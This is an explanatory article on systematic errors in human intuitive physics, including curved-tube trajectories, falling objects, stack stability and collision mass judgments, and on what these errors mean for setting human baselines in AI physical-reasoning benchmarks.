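# Errors in human intuitive physics and the choice of human baselines for AI physical-reasoning tests

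## What are intuitive physics and a human baseline?

Intuitive physics is the everyday, mostly untaught ability to judge and predict how objects behave, such as whether a pile of plates will stand or where a thrown ball will land. Psychologists also call it naive or folk physics. People rely on it constantly with few accidents, yet they get some very simple problems wrong, often in the same way. The best-known problem involves a metal ball shot through a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball travels in a straight line after it leaves the tube. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked 47 students to draw its path. Thirty-three percent drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube and 51 percent did for a spiral one, according to *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor news report on the study.

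Suppose developers give an AI system the spiral problem to find out whether it reasons about physics "at human level". The correct answer is a straight path, but the typical student in that sample drew a curved one. A system that always answers "straight" would do better than the students but would not resemble them, so the developers need to decide whether "human level" means answering correctly or answering as the students typically did.

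The *physical ground truth* of a test question is what happens in the world, or in the simulator that generated the question. A *forward model* is whatever a mind or machine uses to predict what happens next from the present state of a scene. It could be a step-by-step simulation, a rule of thumb or a trained neural network. A *human baseline* is a measured human result on a test, used for comparison with an AI system's result.

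The ground truth for a physics question depends on the conditions the question includes. A heavy ball and a light ball fall together in a vacuum, but in air the heavier one tends to land slightly earlier (Vicovaro, 2023, *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*). The answer "the heavy one lands first" is therefore wrong if the question specifies a vacuum, but can be correct if it includes air.

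A human baseline depends on its conditions even more. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for questions about still images (not physics questions). On the same 960 items, the human baseline was 66.9 percent when people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0 percent when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. This is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions.

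### Being right and answering as people do

*Physion* (2021), a benchmark of simulated physical scenes, gives two reasons for comparing machines with people. First, people already cope well with a wide range of physical environments, so their ability is a sensible target. Second, AI systems that share a space with people need to anticipate how those people understand their surroundings. The first reason favours a system that is right about the physical world, while the second favours one that can reproduce human answers, including wrong ones.

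On most questions this makes no difference. If people's mistakes were pure scatter around the truth, then the average of their answers would be correct, and a system aiming at the truth would respond just like a system aiming at the typical human answer. The two standards call for different answers only where people lean the same wrong way. (Individuals would still score below a perfect system, but no particular mistake would be the human one.)

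A small example shows the difference. A ball rolls off a high counter and lands 75 centimetres from its foot. Two groups of five people guess the distance beforehand:

| | Guesses (cm) | Average (cm) | Average minus truth (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 60, 70, 75, 80, 90 | 75 | 0 |
| Group B | 45, 55, 60, 65, 75 | 60 | −15 |

The guesses in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Group A's errors are *random*, so they cancel in the average. Group B has the same scatter plus a *systematic* error, which shifts everyone's guesses 15 centimetres towards the counter. Each person's error can be written as *b* + *e*, where *b* is the shared part and *e* is that person's own scatter. Averaging over *n* independent people shrinks the scatter by a factor of √*n*, so with 100 people the average typically varies by only 1 centimetre. Averaging doesn't reduce *b*, so the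 average guess of 100 people like those in group B would still be off by about 15 centimetres.

Majority votes on yes-or-no questions behave similarly, but more sharply. If 101 people each independently have a 60 percent chance of being right on an item, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, the majority is wrong just as often. A vote can therefore also hide an error shared by fewer than half the people. In the 1980 sample, a majority vote would be narrowly wrong on the spiral tube but right on the C-shaped tube, even though a third of the students made the same kind of mistake on the C-shaped tube.

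Real test data contain errors that more raters would not remove. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used human answers to 1,200 Physion videos, about 100 per video, and repeatedly split the raters at random into two halves. The halves' majority answers differed on only 4.8 percent of the videos. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.91. Both halves can agree on a wrong answer, and comparing the human vote with the simulator's separate label shows that the majority was wrong on some videos. A new panel of raters would mostly get those videos wrong too.

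### The mechanics behind the questions

Nearly all the problems in this field need only four pieces of school physics.

An object keeps its speed and direction unless a net force acts on it. When a ball rolls through a curved tube lying flat on a table, the wall pushes it towards the inside of the bend, which keeps turning it. That push stops at the opening, so the ball continues in a straight line along the tangent to the curve at that point. Friction with the table slows the ball but does not bend its path.

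**Falling.** Gravity increases an object's downward speed by about 9.8 metres per second every second and does not change its sideways speed. Ignoring air, an object that starts with sideways speed *v* and no vertical speed moves *vt* sideways and ½*gt*² down in *t* seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Its path is a parabola and does not depend on its mass. The ball in the guessing example left the counter at 1.5 metres per second and fell for half a second, so it moved about 1.2 metres down and 75 centimetres sideways.

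**Centre of mass and support.** The centre of mass is the average position of an object's mass, and an object balances as if all its weight acted there. A block resting on a table stays put if that point lies above the area of support. In a stack, the combined centre of mass of everything above each level must lie over the support at that level. For example, two identical 20-centimetre blocks will tip if the lower one sticks out 8 centimetres past the table edge and the upper one sticks out 8 centimetres past the lower. Each block alone would balance in its position on what is directly beneath it. But the lower block's centre is 2 centimetres inside the table edge and the upper block's is 6 centimetres outside it, so their combined centre is 2 centimetres outside. Height alone does not determine whether a stack stands, although a smaller nudge can topple a tall, narrow one.

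**Conservation of momentum.** Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total stays the same in a collision if no outside force acts. A 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has 6 units of momentum. If it hits a stationary 1-kilogram ball and they stick, both move off at 2 metres per second. If they bounce without losing energy, the heavy ball continues at 1 metre per second and the light one leaves at 4. The total is 6 either way, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing how bouncy the objects are. While they touch, the balls push on each other equally hard, whatever their masses.

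### Four ways of putting the question

The tube problem comes in several versions. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, gave it to three groups of students. One group drew the ball's path on a diagram. Another looked at a real spiral of clear tubing and picked one of six printed paths. The third had to catch the ball as it came out and could start reaching only after it passed a mark, which left little time to adjust the reach. Any curved line in a drawing counted as an error, while a catching attempt counted as correct if the hand was within an inch of the true path. "Error rate" therefore means something a little different in each version. According to *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains*, people's physical intuitions vary mainly with the task.

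In the older formats, people draw a path or act on an object. AI tests mostly use two others, which are easier to score in large numbers. One is outcome prediction, in which the respondent sees the start of an event and says how it ends. Physion's raters watched about a second and a half of a simulated scene and said whether two marked objects would touch. A yes-or-no answer like this reveals little about the predicted path, because someone can be right that the objects will touch but wrong about how. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, object that such tests also fail to isolate any particular physical concept.

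In the remaining format, the task is to judge whether an event is possible at all. For *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated each video from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and a majority vote decided the verdict. The impossible events are obvious ones, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls. Adults seldom get these wrong (the vote was right on 96.4 percent of the main set), so a test of this kind has little room for systematic human error, and the correct answers are nearly the same as the answers people give. In the tube problem, by contrast, the wrong path looks reasonable to many people.

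### The violation-of-expectation method

Because infants cannot rate videos, developmental psychologists show them a possible and an impossible event and compare their reactions, usually by how long they look. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box in its way. In the possible event, the screen stopped at the hidden box, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that motion many times. The difference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path.

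The standing objection is that infants may be reacting to a visual difference between the events rather than to the physics. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants, covering reasoning about both objects and people. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, and 1.7 seconds longer at events that were only visually new. Age predicted the first effect and prior habituation predicted the second, which is evidence against reducing one to the other. There was mixed evidence, though, that journals had favoured positive results. Researchers can also measure pupil size, but *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* reports no clear general effect on it in 9- to 10-month-olds.

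For machines, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. A video prediction model receives the first part of a clip and predicts the rest, and the researchers measure how far the prediction lies from what the clip contains. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a matched pair of videos as

S = E(impossible) − E(possible),

where E is the average prediction error. If S is above zero, the model gets the pair right. The matching has to be strict, or the model could pass on looks alone. Piloto and colleagues cut their impossible videos together from frames of the possible ones, so that both kinds contain the same images and even the same pairs of neighbouring images. Bordes and colleagues use sets of four: a ball rolling straight on is possible on a clear path and impossible with a brick in the way, and the reverse holds for a ball that swerves.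 Models that answer in text give no comparable error, so Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, simply asked them which of two videos was impossible.

The scoring assumes that a model whose predictions capture real physics will show lower surprise on plausible videos, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states. Even if that is true, lower surprise on the plausible video does not show that a model captures real physics, because it can have other causes, much as with the infants. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) built a case that separates the possible explanations. A simulated sphere drops towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at platform height or keeps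 falling. Stopping is physically lawful over the platform and impossible over the opening. V-JEPA 2, a video prediction model from Meta, had higher average error for stopping in both settings. Its score therefore followed the motion regardless of whether that motion was possible, and over the platform the impossible fall got the lower "surprise".

Xu and Cai found a related problem by measuring error only at the place and time of the violation. They trained a related model on head-camera video from young children and tested it on 150 video pairs. This local score and the usual whole-video score gave opposite results on 28.7 percent of the pairs. On 19 pairs, the model passed by the whole-video score but failed by the local score.

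## What mistakes do people make about how objects move?

Most of the well-known mistakes about motion concern what an object does after something stops steering, carrying or pushing it. Some people expect the earlier influence to continue, for example that a ball will keep curving after it leaves a curved tube. Others expect the object to lose motion that it actually keeps. Researchers have reproduced these errors many times, though in several of the studies only a minority of people made them.

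### Curved tubes

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked 47 students about a ball whirling on a string that breaks, as well as about the C-shaped and spiral tubes. Fifteen of the students had no physics education, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course, The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time. Thirty percent of the students expected the ball to keep curving after the string broke. Students who drew a curve for one problem tended to draw one for another, according to Dye's master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Curvilinear Impetus Bias* (2013), so the errors were concentrated among some students rather than being slips spread evenly over the group.

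Later researchers asked the question in other ways. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, stopped 80 students in a university hallway and showed them a real tube of clear plastic, coiled through one and a half turns on a flat board. The students drew the path a ball bearing would take on leaving the tube and the path water would take on leaving a hose, and half of them drew the water first. A drawing counted as correct if the path left the tube along the tangent and bent by no more than 10 degrees. Risch (2010), in *Investigations about Science Misconceptions*, gave a 15-minute questionnaire to 941 students in their first week of engineering and related courses at four German universities. The questionnaire showed one tube with one half-turn and another with three.

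| Study | Problem | People | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCloskey and colleagues | C-shaped tube | 47 | at most 67% |
| McCloskey and colleagues | Spiral tube | 47 | at most 49% |
| McCloskey and colleagues | Ball on a string | 47 | at most 70% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Real spiral tube, ball | 80 | 39% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Same tube, water | 80 | 66% |
| Risch | Tube with one half-turn | 941 | at least 86% |
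| Risch | Tube with three half-turns | 941 | at least 76% |

(The 1980 figures are upper limits because they come from the share of curved answers, and a straight line in the wrong direction would also be wrong. Risch's are lower limits because one category of wrong answer covers mistakes on either tube or both.)

The plastic tube and Risch's longer tube both turn the ball through 540 degrees, yet only 39 percent of the people given the plastic tube problem answered correctly, compared with at least 76 percent of Risch's German students. The German students had chosen to study engineering, and their question told them that the balls moved at high speed and that no external forces acted. Any of these differences could have helped, and we can't tell from the two studies which ones did. The statement that "half of people get the tube problem wrong" is therefore not much use as a human baseline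 unless it also says who was tested and what they were told.

The amount of turning matters too. In Risch's sample, about 3 percent expected the ball to keep curving after one half-turn, and about 13 percent did after three. Students' reasons in a second experiment by Kaiser and colleagues fit this pattern. The researchers added a rifle with a curved barrel to the ball and water problems, and asked 41 of the 81 participants to explain their answers. Some who expected the bullet to fly straight but the ball to curve pointed out that the barrel turned through only 360 degrees. Others thought that a fast object had less chance to "pick up" curvature, or that water would not acquire a curving momentum as a ball would. One participant with two years of high-school physics and top grades expected bullets and water to go straight but the ball to curve around the outside of the tube.

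Solving the water problem first did little to help students solve the ball problem. Among students in the first experiment who got the water problem right, 15 of 26 solved the ball problem when it came second and 10 of 27 when it came first, a difference that could be due to chance.

Physics courses had a modest effect. Hubbard (2022) reports in a review, *The possibility of an impetus heuristic*, that in studies by McCloskey and co-workers, people without high-school physics made the most errors and people with a college physics course made the fewest. In the second experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, only 24 of the 43 participants with some physics were right about the ball, against 15 of the 38 without, and groups of that size could differ this much by chance. The error also does not simply shrink with age. In the drawings that Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) collected for *Development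 of intuitive theories of motion*, preschoolers did as well as college students.

### Dropping something while moving

Suppose someone walks at a steady 1.5 metres per second and lets a ball drop from a height of 1.25 metres. The fall takes

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(2 × 1.25 / 9.8) ≈ 0.505 seconds.

When the walker lets go, the ball starts to fall but keeps its forward speed. It therefore travels 1.5 × 0.505 ≈ 0.76 metres forward while it falls. The walker moves forward the same distance, so the ball lands directly below the hand that dropped it. (Air resistance changes this by less than a centimetre for a solid wooden ball 5 centimetres across.) Seen from the side of the road, the ball's path is a curve that starts horizontal and gets steeper. After half the fall time, the ball has covered half the forward distance, 38 centimetres, but has dropped only a quarter of the height, 31 centimetres.

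A common wrong answer is that the ball falls straight down from the point of release. Psychologists call this the *straight-down belief*. The table compares it with some other possible answers.

| Predicted path | Distance ahead of release point | Position relative to the walker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward curve (correct) | 0.76 m | level |
| Straight down | 0 m | 0.76 m behind |
| Forward for 0.2 seconds, then straight down | 0.30 m | 0.46 m behind |
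| Slanting straight line to the right spot | 0.76 m | level |

Someone who draws the slanting line has the wrong path but the right landing point, so a test that asked only where the ball lands would count that answer as correct. The question should also specify a viewpoint, because otherwise it has two defensible answers. The walker sees the ball drop straight down, since both move forward together, so "straight down" is wrong only as a description of the ball's path relative to the ground.

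Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, reported that 36 percent of people predicted that a ball dropped from a flying aeroplane would fall straight down, when it would actually follow a forward arc. That share is large given how familiar this kind of motion is, since keys dropped while walking land nearby and not a pace behind.

The mistaken belief that a moving object will fall straight down seems to depend partly on whether something is carrying it. A ball that rolls off a table at 1.5 metres per second follows the same path as one dropped from the same height by someone walking at that speed. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) asked children about a ball rolling off a table and a ball dropped from a moving model train. The youngest children generally expected the ball to fall straight down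 in both cases. Older children were more aware that the ball would keep moving forward when it rolled off the table.

Another of Risch's questions has the same structure without a carrier. A rocket coasts sideways through space and then fires its engines at right angles to its motion. The steady thrust acts as gravity does on a falling object, so the path is again a parabola. Of the 941 students, 55 percent chose the parabola. Only 9 percent chose a path purely in the direction of the thrust, as if the sideways motion had vanished, which is equivalent to falling straight down. Another 19 percent chose a slanting straight line. For the rocket's motion after the engines stopped, 15 percent chose a curve, although no force was left to bend its path.

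### The speed of a thrown ball

People also misjudge how fast things move along a path already drawn for them. A ball thrown up and across to another person slows down as it rises and speeds up as it falls. It is fastest as it leaves the thrower's hand. Without air, it would reach that speed again at the catch if it were caught at the height it was thrown from.

Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, gave 176 students a drawing of one stick figure throwing a ball to another. The students marked where they thought the ball moved fastest, on average near the middle of the flight, and then chose a description of how its speed changed. Forty-seven percent chose one in which the ball speeds up after it leaves the hand.

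The share of correct answers depended on which drawing students saw. Of the 84 who saw a curved path, 27 (32 percent) chose the only correct description, that the ball first slows down and then speeds up. Thirty-one chose the reverse, so the most popular answer was physically impossible. The other 92 students saw a straight path, which approximates a fast, flat throw. Hecht and Bertamini accepted either constant speed (ignoring air resistance) or steady slowing (including it), and 39 students (42 percent) gave one of those answers.

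Of the 84 students, 37 answered that the ball gains speed after release, which is wrong under any reading of the question. Some of the others may have thought only about the ball's progress across the field, in which case constant speed or steady slowing would be reasonable answers for the curved path too. Counting those answers as correct would raise the score from 32 to 54 percent.

Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people project their own throwing motion onto the ball. The thrower's hand speeds up until release, and people may assume that the ball keeps speeding up afterward. Risch's rocket question shows the opposite error, in which people miss continued acceleration while a force is acting. A rocket with its engines at full thrust keeps getting faster, and 48 percent of the students said so. Thirty-four percent thought that its speed would rise and then level off, and 16 percent thought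 that it would stay constant. According to Hubbard's review, people also tend to judge the speed of a ball rolling downhill by how steep the hill is at that point, but its speed depends on how far it has descended since it started.

### Heavy and light objects

The belief that heavier objects fall faster is harder to score, because air makes it partly true. When a sphere falls at speed *v*, its downward acceleration is

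*a* = *g* − *kv*²/*m*,

where *m* is its mass and *k* depends on its size and shape and on the density of the air. For two smooth spheres of the same size *k* is the same, so the air pushes back equally hard on both at a given speed, but that push slows the lighter one more.

*Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two spheres 5 centimetres across, a wooden one of 55 grams and a polystyrene one of 5 grams. At 5 metres per second, air resistance reduces the acceleration of the wooden sphere by about 0.25 metres per second squared and that of the polystyrene sphere by 2.8. The wooden sphere falls 2 metres in 0.64 seconds and the polystyrene one in 0.66. When the wooden sphere lands, the polystyrene one is only about 12 centimetres from the floor, even though the wooden sphere has eleven times its mass.

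The difference in landing time between heavier and lighter objects is easier to notice when they fall from greater heights. Vicovaro (2019) recounts an experiment by the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli (1598–1671), who dropped two clay balls of equal size from about 85 metres. One weighed twice as much as the other and landed 0.83 seconds earlier.

Vicovaro and colleagues tested whether people's expectations match these small effects by showing them life-size virtual spheres of wood and polystyrene falling from about 2 metres. In separate experiments, people adjusted the fall until it looked natural, compared falls in a vacuum with falls through air, and estimated where the sphere would be after a given time. The apparent material had a strong effect, but people did not take proper account of air drag. Vicovaro reports in the later review that they accepted speeds that were too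 high to be physically possible for the wooden sphere and too low for the polystyrene one. People correctly expect the wooden sphere to fall faster through air, but they greatly overestimate the difference. This belief persists even when people handle the real objects before predicting how fast they will fall, and some university physics students hold it too.

These experiments measured what looks natural to people, so they don't give a percentage of people who were right. They also show why a yes-or-no question about weight is a poor test. Someone who expects the wooden ball to land a fiftieth of a second earlier gives the same answer as someone who expects a gap of half a second.

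### The impetus belief

McCloskey proposed in 1983 that many errors about moving objects come from the belief that setting an object in motion gives it "an internal force or 'impetus' that serves to maintain the motion" (quoted in Cooke and Breedin). Newton's physics has no such force. People who hold the belief think the impetus gradually fades, either by itself or because of outside influences, and the object slows down and stops.

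McCloskey's evidence came partly from 13 people who thought aloud while solving motion problems and then answered questions about their reasoning at length. By McCloskey's count, 11 of them held the belief. Cooke and Breedin consider this weak evidence for a general theory, and they doubt that people's answers come from a coherent theory at all.

The belief can explain people's answers to the tube problem if they think impetus can be curved. On this view, the tube gives the ball a tendency to turn, which runs out after the ball leaves, so its path gradually straightens. Some of the students in the 1980 study described this in interviews. People sometimes act on such ideas too. In a 1983 experiment by McCloskey and Kohl, a quarter of the participants moved a puck through a curved passage in a way that suggested they expected it to keep curving. Across laboratory studies of this kind, including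 one about a pendulum with a cut string, Hubbard puts the share of people whose answers fit an impetus belief at 30 to 50 percent.

A false belief about motion can still lead to useful predictions. In 1577 Paulus Puchner drew a chart for Saxon gunners in which a cannonball rises in a straight line, turns through an arc of a circle and then drops vertically. Hecht and Bertamini, who reprint the chart, think Puchner's method of aiming was accurate enough for its time. Similarly, someone who believes that a push "wears off" will correctly predict that a pushed box slides a little way across the floor and stops.

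Not all the errors fit the impetus account. If impetus fades from the moment of release, a thrown ball should be fastest as it leaves the hand, but nearly half of Hecht and Bertamini's students thought otherwise. Hubbard replies that people may think the ball keeps accelerating briefly after release, and Hecht and Bertamini suggest something similar.

The belief that a ball dropped by a walker falls straight down poses a different problem for the impetus theory. The walker's hand has been moving the ball forward at 1.5 metres per second, so one might expect the ball to have forward impetus when released. Hubbard answers that, in the impetus theory, an object gains impetus when another object makes contact with it and sets it moving, whereas dropping an object only ends a contact. But a breaking string also only ends a contact, yet 30 percent of the students in 1980 expected the ball to keep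 some of its circular motion. An account of the straight-down error therefore has to explain why people think a whirling string gives the ball impetus but a walking hand does not.

Dye suggests that people wrongly expect balls to follow curved paths because people themselves move that way. She and her co-workers drew a large chalk spiral on the ground and asked people to run out of it as fast as they could, towards a curved finish line eight feet from the exit. On average the runners kept curving after leaving the spiral, as did children aged two to five in a smaller version. The researchers then asked college students to predict the paths of a ball leaving a spiral tube and a person leaving a chalk spiral, and the students expected both to curve by the same amount.

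Physics teachers made the opposite mistake. They correctly predicted that the ball would leave in a straight line, but they expected the person to do so too. Dye concludes that training had only changed which case the teachers treated as the model for both, and had not taught them to distinguish the two.

The runners' tracks show that people could have learned the curve from watching or feeling human movement, but not that they did. Students who believed in curved impetus might apply it to both balls and runners. Dye also tested rats in a spiral maze, and they did not curve as people do. If that result is sound, the model for the error would have to be human movement in particular, though Dye acknowledges weaknesses in the maze and the procedure. McCloskey and Kohl had earlier suggested an inanimate object as the model, a wheel that keeps turning for a while after someone spins it. This would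 also explain why people expect the curving to die away, since they have seen wheels slow down and stop.

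## What mistakes do people make about support and collisions?

The tube, the dropped ball and the throw each involve one moving object, while the outcome of a stack or collision depends on two or more objects. People judge most everyday cases well, and many of their errors occur in close cases, such as a stack that barely stands or a ball that hits a slightly heavier ball.

### Stacks that stand but look sure to fall

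For identical blocks, the combined centre of mass that must lie over each support is the average position of their midpoints.

Suppose three identical blocks are each 20 centimetres long. The second sits on the first, 12 centimetres to the right, so its midpoint is 2 centimetres past the first block's edge and it would fall if left alone. If the third block is placed on top, only 4 centimetres to the right of the first, the combined centre of mass of the upper two is (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 centimetres to the right of the first block's midpoint. This is 2 centimetres inside the edge, so the stack stands. If the top block slides another 5 centimetres to the right, the combined centre moves to 10.5 centimetres and the stack falls.

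Someone who looked only at how far the second block sticks out would expect the first version to fall. The same habit can make an unstable stack look safe.

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, tested people on much more complicated stacks. They showed 13 people 60 computer-drawn towers of ten randomly stacked blocks and asked "Will this tower fall?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw every tower six times and watched a simulation of the outcome after each answer. When the ratings were converted into yes-or-no answers, 66 percent matched the simulation, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. People did no better in the later rounds than in the first, despite the feedback.

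A score of 66 percent seems low for a task people are supposed to be good at. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* describes a theory that people can estimate the stability of stacked objects but have wrong ideas about ballistic motion. The choice of towers probably explains much of the low score. Battaglia and colleagues point out that everyday arrangements tend to be more clearly stable or unstable than the towers they used. The 66 percent is therefore a score on hard cases, and the same people would set a higher human baseline on a test with easier towers.

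Much of the error was systematic. The average ratings had a correlation of only 0.64 with the simulated outcomes. But when another ten people rated the towers without any feedback, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the first group, so the two groups must have been making many of the same mistakes. (Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is not error at all, since a cautious rating of 4 or 5 can't match an outcome in which the tower simply stands.)

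One delicately balanced tower in the set stayed up, yet people rated it among the most likely to fall. Battaglia and colleagues attribute this to people's uncertainty about exactly where the blocks are, since most towers that look almost like this one do fall.

People did take account of mass as well as shape. In another experiment, colour showed which blocks were ten times as heavy as the others. Ratings of the same arrangement changed when the heavy and light blocks swapped places, largely in line with simulations that included the masses.

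### Erring on the side of safety

People tend to judge barely stable objects as unstable, and the balanced tower is an extreme case of this bias. *Human Causal Perception in a Cube-Stacking Task* (Bahr, Zetzsche and Maldonado, 2025) examines the bias using stacks of two cubes. In an online experiment with no time limit, 33 people saw 300 stacks, each from three viewpoints, and judged whether the upper cube would end up touching the floor if the stack were built in real life. The researchers chose the cubes' positions and rotations at random so that about half of the stacks would collapse.

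A cube stacked on another stays up as long as its centre is above the lower cube's top face. Bahr and colleagues used people's answers to estimate the region in which each person judged the stack stable. The region looked more like a diamond, with the corners of the face cut off, than the smaller square that would result if people simply kept a safety margin. Most people rejected stable stacks in which the upper cube's centre was near a corner. Some got the corners right but made errors near the middle of the edges.

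A diamond that just reached the middle of each edge would cover half of the face. Someone who judged only the positions inside it stable would reject half of the stable positions. The size of the region differed from person to person. Bahr and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking about what would happen if something disturbed the stack, since a cube near a corner is vulnerable to pushes from more directions than one near the middle of an edge.

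According to Bahr and colleagues, Samuel and Kerzel found a similar bias in 2011 with irregular two-dimensional shapes. People had three seconds to say whether a shape would fall left, fall right or stay put. After hearing how the centre of mass determines the answer, they judged the same shapes again. The bias shrank, especially in people who had shown a large one, but it did not disappear.

The same people also marked where they thought the centre of mass was. Their marks were slightly off, away from the direction of the fall. This error should have made the shapes seem more stable than they were, so it can't explain the bias. Samuel and Kerzel suggest that people keep a security margin, because it is safer to distrust a stable object than to trust an unstable one. In support of this, the bias was larger for wide shapes, which people may take to be heavier and so more dangerous.

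Height may also mislead people, since a tall, narrow stack really is easier to knock over, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for visible offset, which Bahr and colleagues varied directly. Battaglia and colleagues show two towers of equal height that people rated very differently. They also tried to predict people's ratings from combinations of visible features, including the number, positions and heights of the blocks. These predictions were worse than those of a physical simulation with some uncertainty added, even in a follow-up in which all the towers were equally tall. The results count against the idea that people just follow a rule like "tall stacks fall", but they do not measure how much extra height alone would change a person's answer.

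In *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) asked people whether tilted objects would fall off a table. Bahr and colleagues report that people seemed to rely mainly on the position of the object's geometric centre, and again judged that barely stable objects would fall. No combination of geometric features fully explained this bias.

Memory may also introduce errors. *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers* (Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl, 2026) reports a bias for physical stability in visual working memory, the short-term store for what someone has just seen. People's answers could therefore depend on whether the tower stays on the screen while they respond.

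### Working out mass from a collision

The motion of two colliding objects reveals which is heavier. Call their masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, their velocities before the collision *u*₁ and *u*₂, and their velocities afterwards *v*₁ and *v*₂, counting motion to the right as positive. Total momentum stays the same, so

*m*₁*u*₁ + *m*₂*u*₂ = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂.

Collecting the terms for each object gives *m*₁(*u*₁ − *v*₁) = *m*₂(*v*₂ − *u*₂), and therefore

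*m*₁/*m*₂ = (*v*₂ − *u*₂) / (*u*₁ − *v*₁).

In a collision, the heavier object's velocity changes less. Suppose a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits a stationary ball and stops, and the second ball moves off at 1 metre per second. The ratio of the first ball's mass to the second's is (1 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1/2, so the second ball is twice as heavy. The velocities determine only this ratio, so balls of 1 and 2 kilograms would move exactly as balls of 10 and 20 kilograms would.

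The formula does not include bounciness, which physicists measure with the *coefficient of restitution*, *e*. This is the speed at which the objects separate divided by the speed at which they approached. It is close to 1 for billiard balls, 0 for lumps of wet clay that stick together, and 0.5 in the worked example. Someone who judged mass correctly from the velocities would be right about both clay and billiard balls.

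The psychologist Sverker Runeson proposed that people perceive relative mass directly in this way. Todd and Warren tested the proposal in 1982, as Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) describe in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*. In one experiment, people watched two objects collide on a screen and said which was heavier. The less bouncy the collision, the less accurate they were, so bounciness did affect their judgments.

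### The motor-object bias

In Todd and Warren's other experiment, a moving object hit a stationary one, and people judged which was heavier. They were accurate when the moving object was heavier, but when the stationary object was heavier, they often still chose the moving one. Psychologists call the initially moving object the *motor object*, and the tendency to judge it heavier the *motor-object bias*.

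The table shows the results for perfectly bouncy collisions in which the struck object was heavier. The percentages come from *Understanding Collision Dynamics* (Gilden and Proffitt, 1989). The speeds follow from the laws of mechanics for an object arriving at 3 metres per second.

| Mass of moving object relative to struck object | Moving object rebounds at | Struck object leaves at | Correct answers |
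| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 90% |
| One half | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 75% |
| Two thirds | 0.6 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 48% |

People were much more accurate when the moving object was the heavier one. Difficulty in telling similar masses apart would lower accuracy towards 50 percent as the masses became more similar, but it would not produce this imbalance.

Sanborn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 people and four levels of bounciness. They estimated the mass ratio at which people would be evenly split over which object was heavier. Without a bias, people would be evenly split when the masses were equal.

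| Coefficient of restitution | Mass ratio at the even split (moving/struck) | How much heavier the struck object had to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.1 times |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.7 times |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 3.7 times |

The bias was clear in the two less bouncy conditions, but in the other two it was small enough to be due to chance. The figure of 3.7 is imprecise. It exceeds the largest mass ratio tested, which was 3, and the data are compatible with a value as low as 1.3.

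In the worked example, *e* is 0.5 and the struck ball is twice as heavy as the arriving ball. People were evenly split at a slightly smaller mass ratio, so on these figures close to half of the answers would wrongly name the arriving ball as the heavier one.

The bias appears even when both objects are moving before the collision. Sanborn and colleagues also repeated Todd and Warren's experiment in which two objects approach each other, with 20 people. The initially faster object tended to seem heavier at every level of bounciness they tested. People were evenly split on which was heavier when the faster object had about 80 percent of the slower one's mass.

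### The speed and ricochet heuristics

Todd and Warren identified one rule that people seemed to be using, that the object moving faster after the collision is lighter. Gilden and Proffitt argued that one rule couldn't explain all the results and proposed two:

- the object that moves faster after the collision is lighter;
- the object that bounces back, or is deflected through the larger angle, is lighter.

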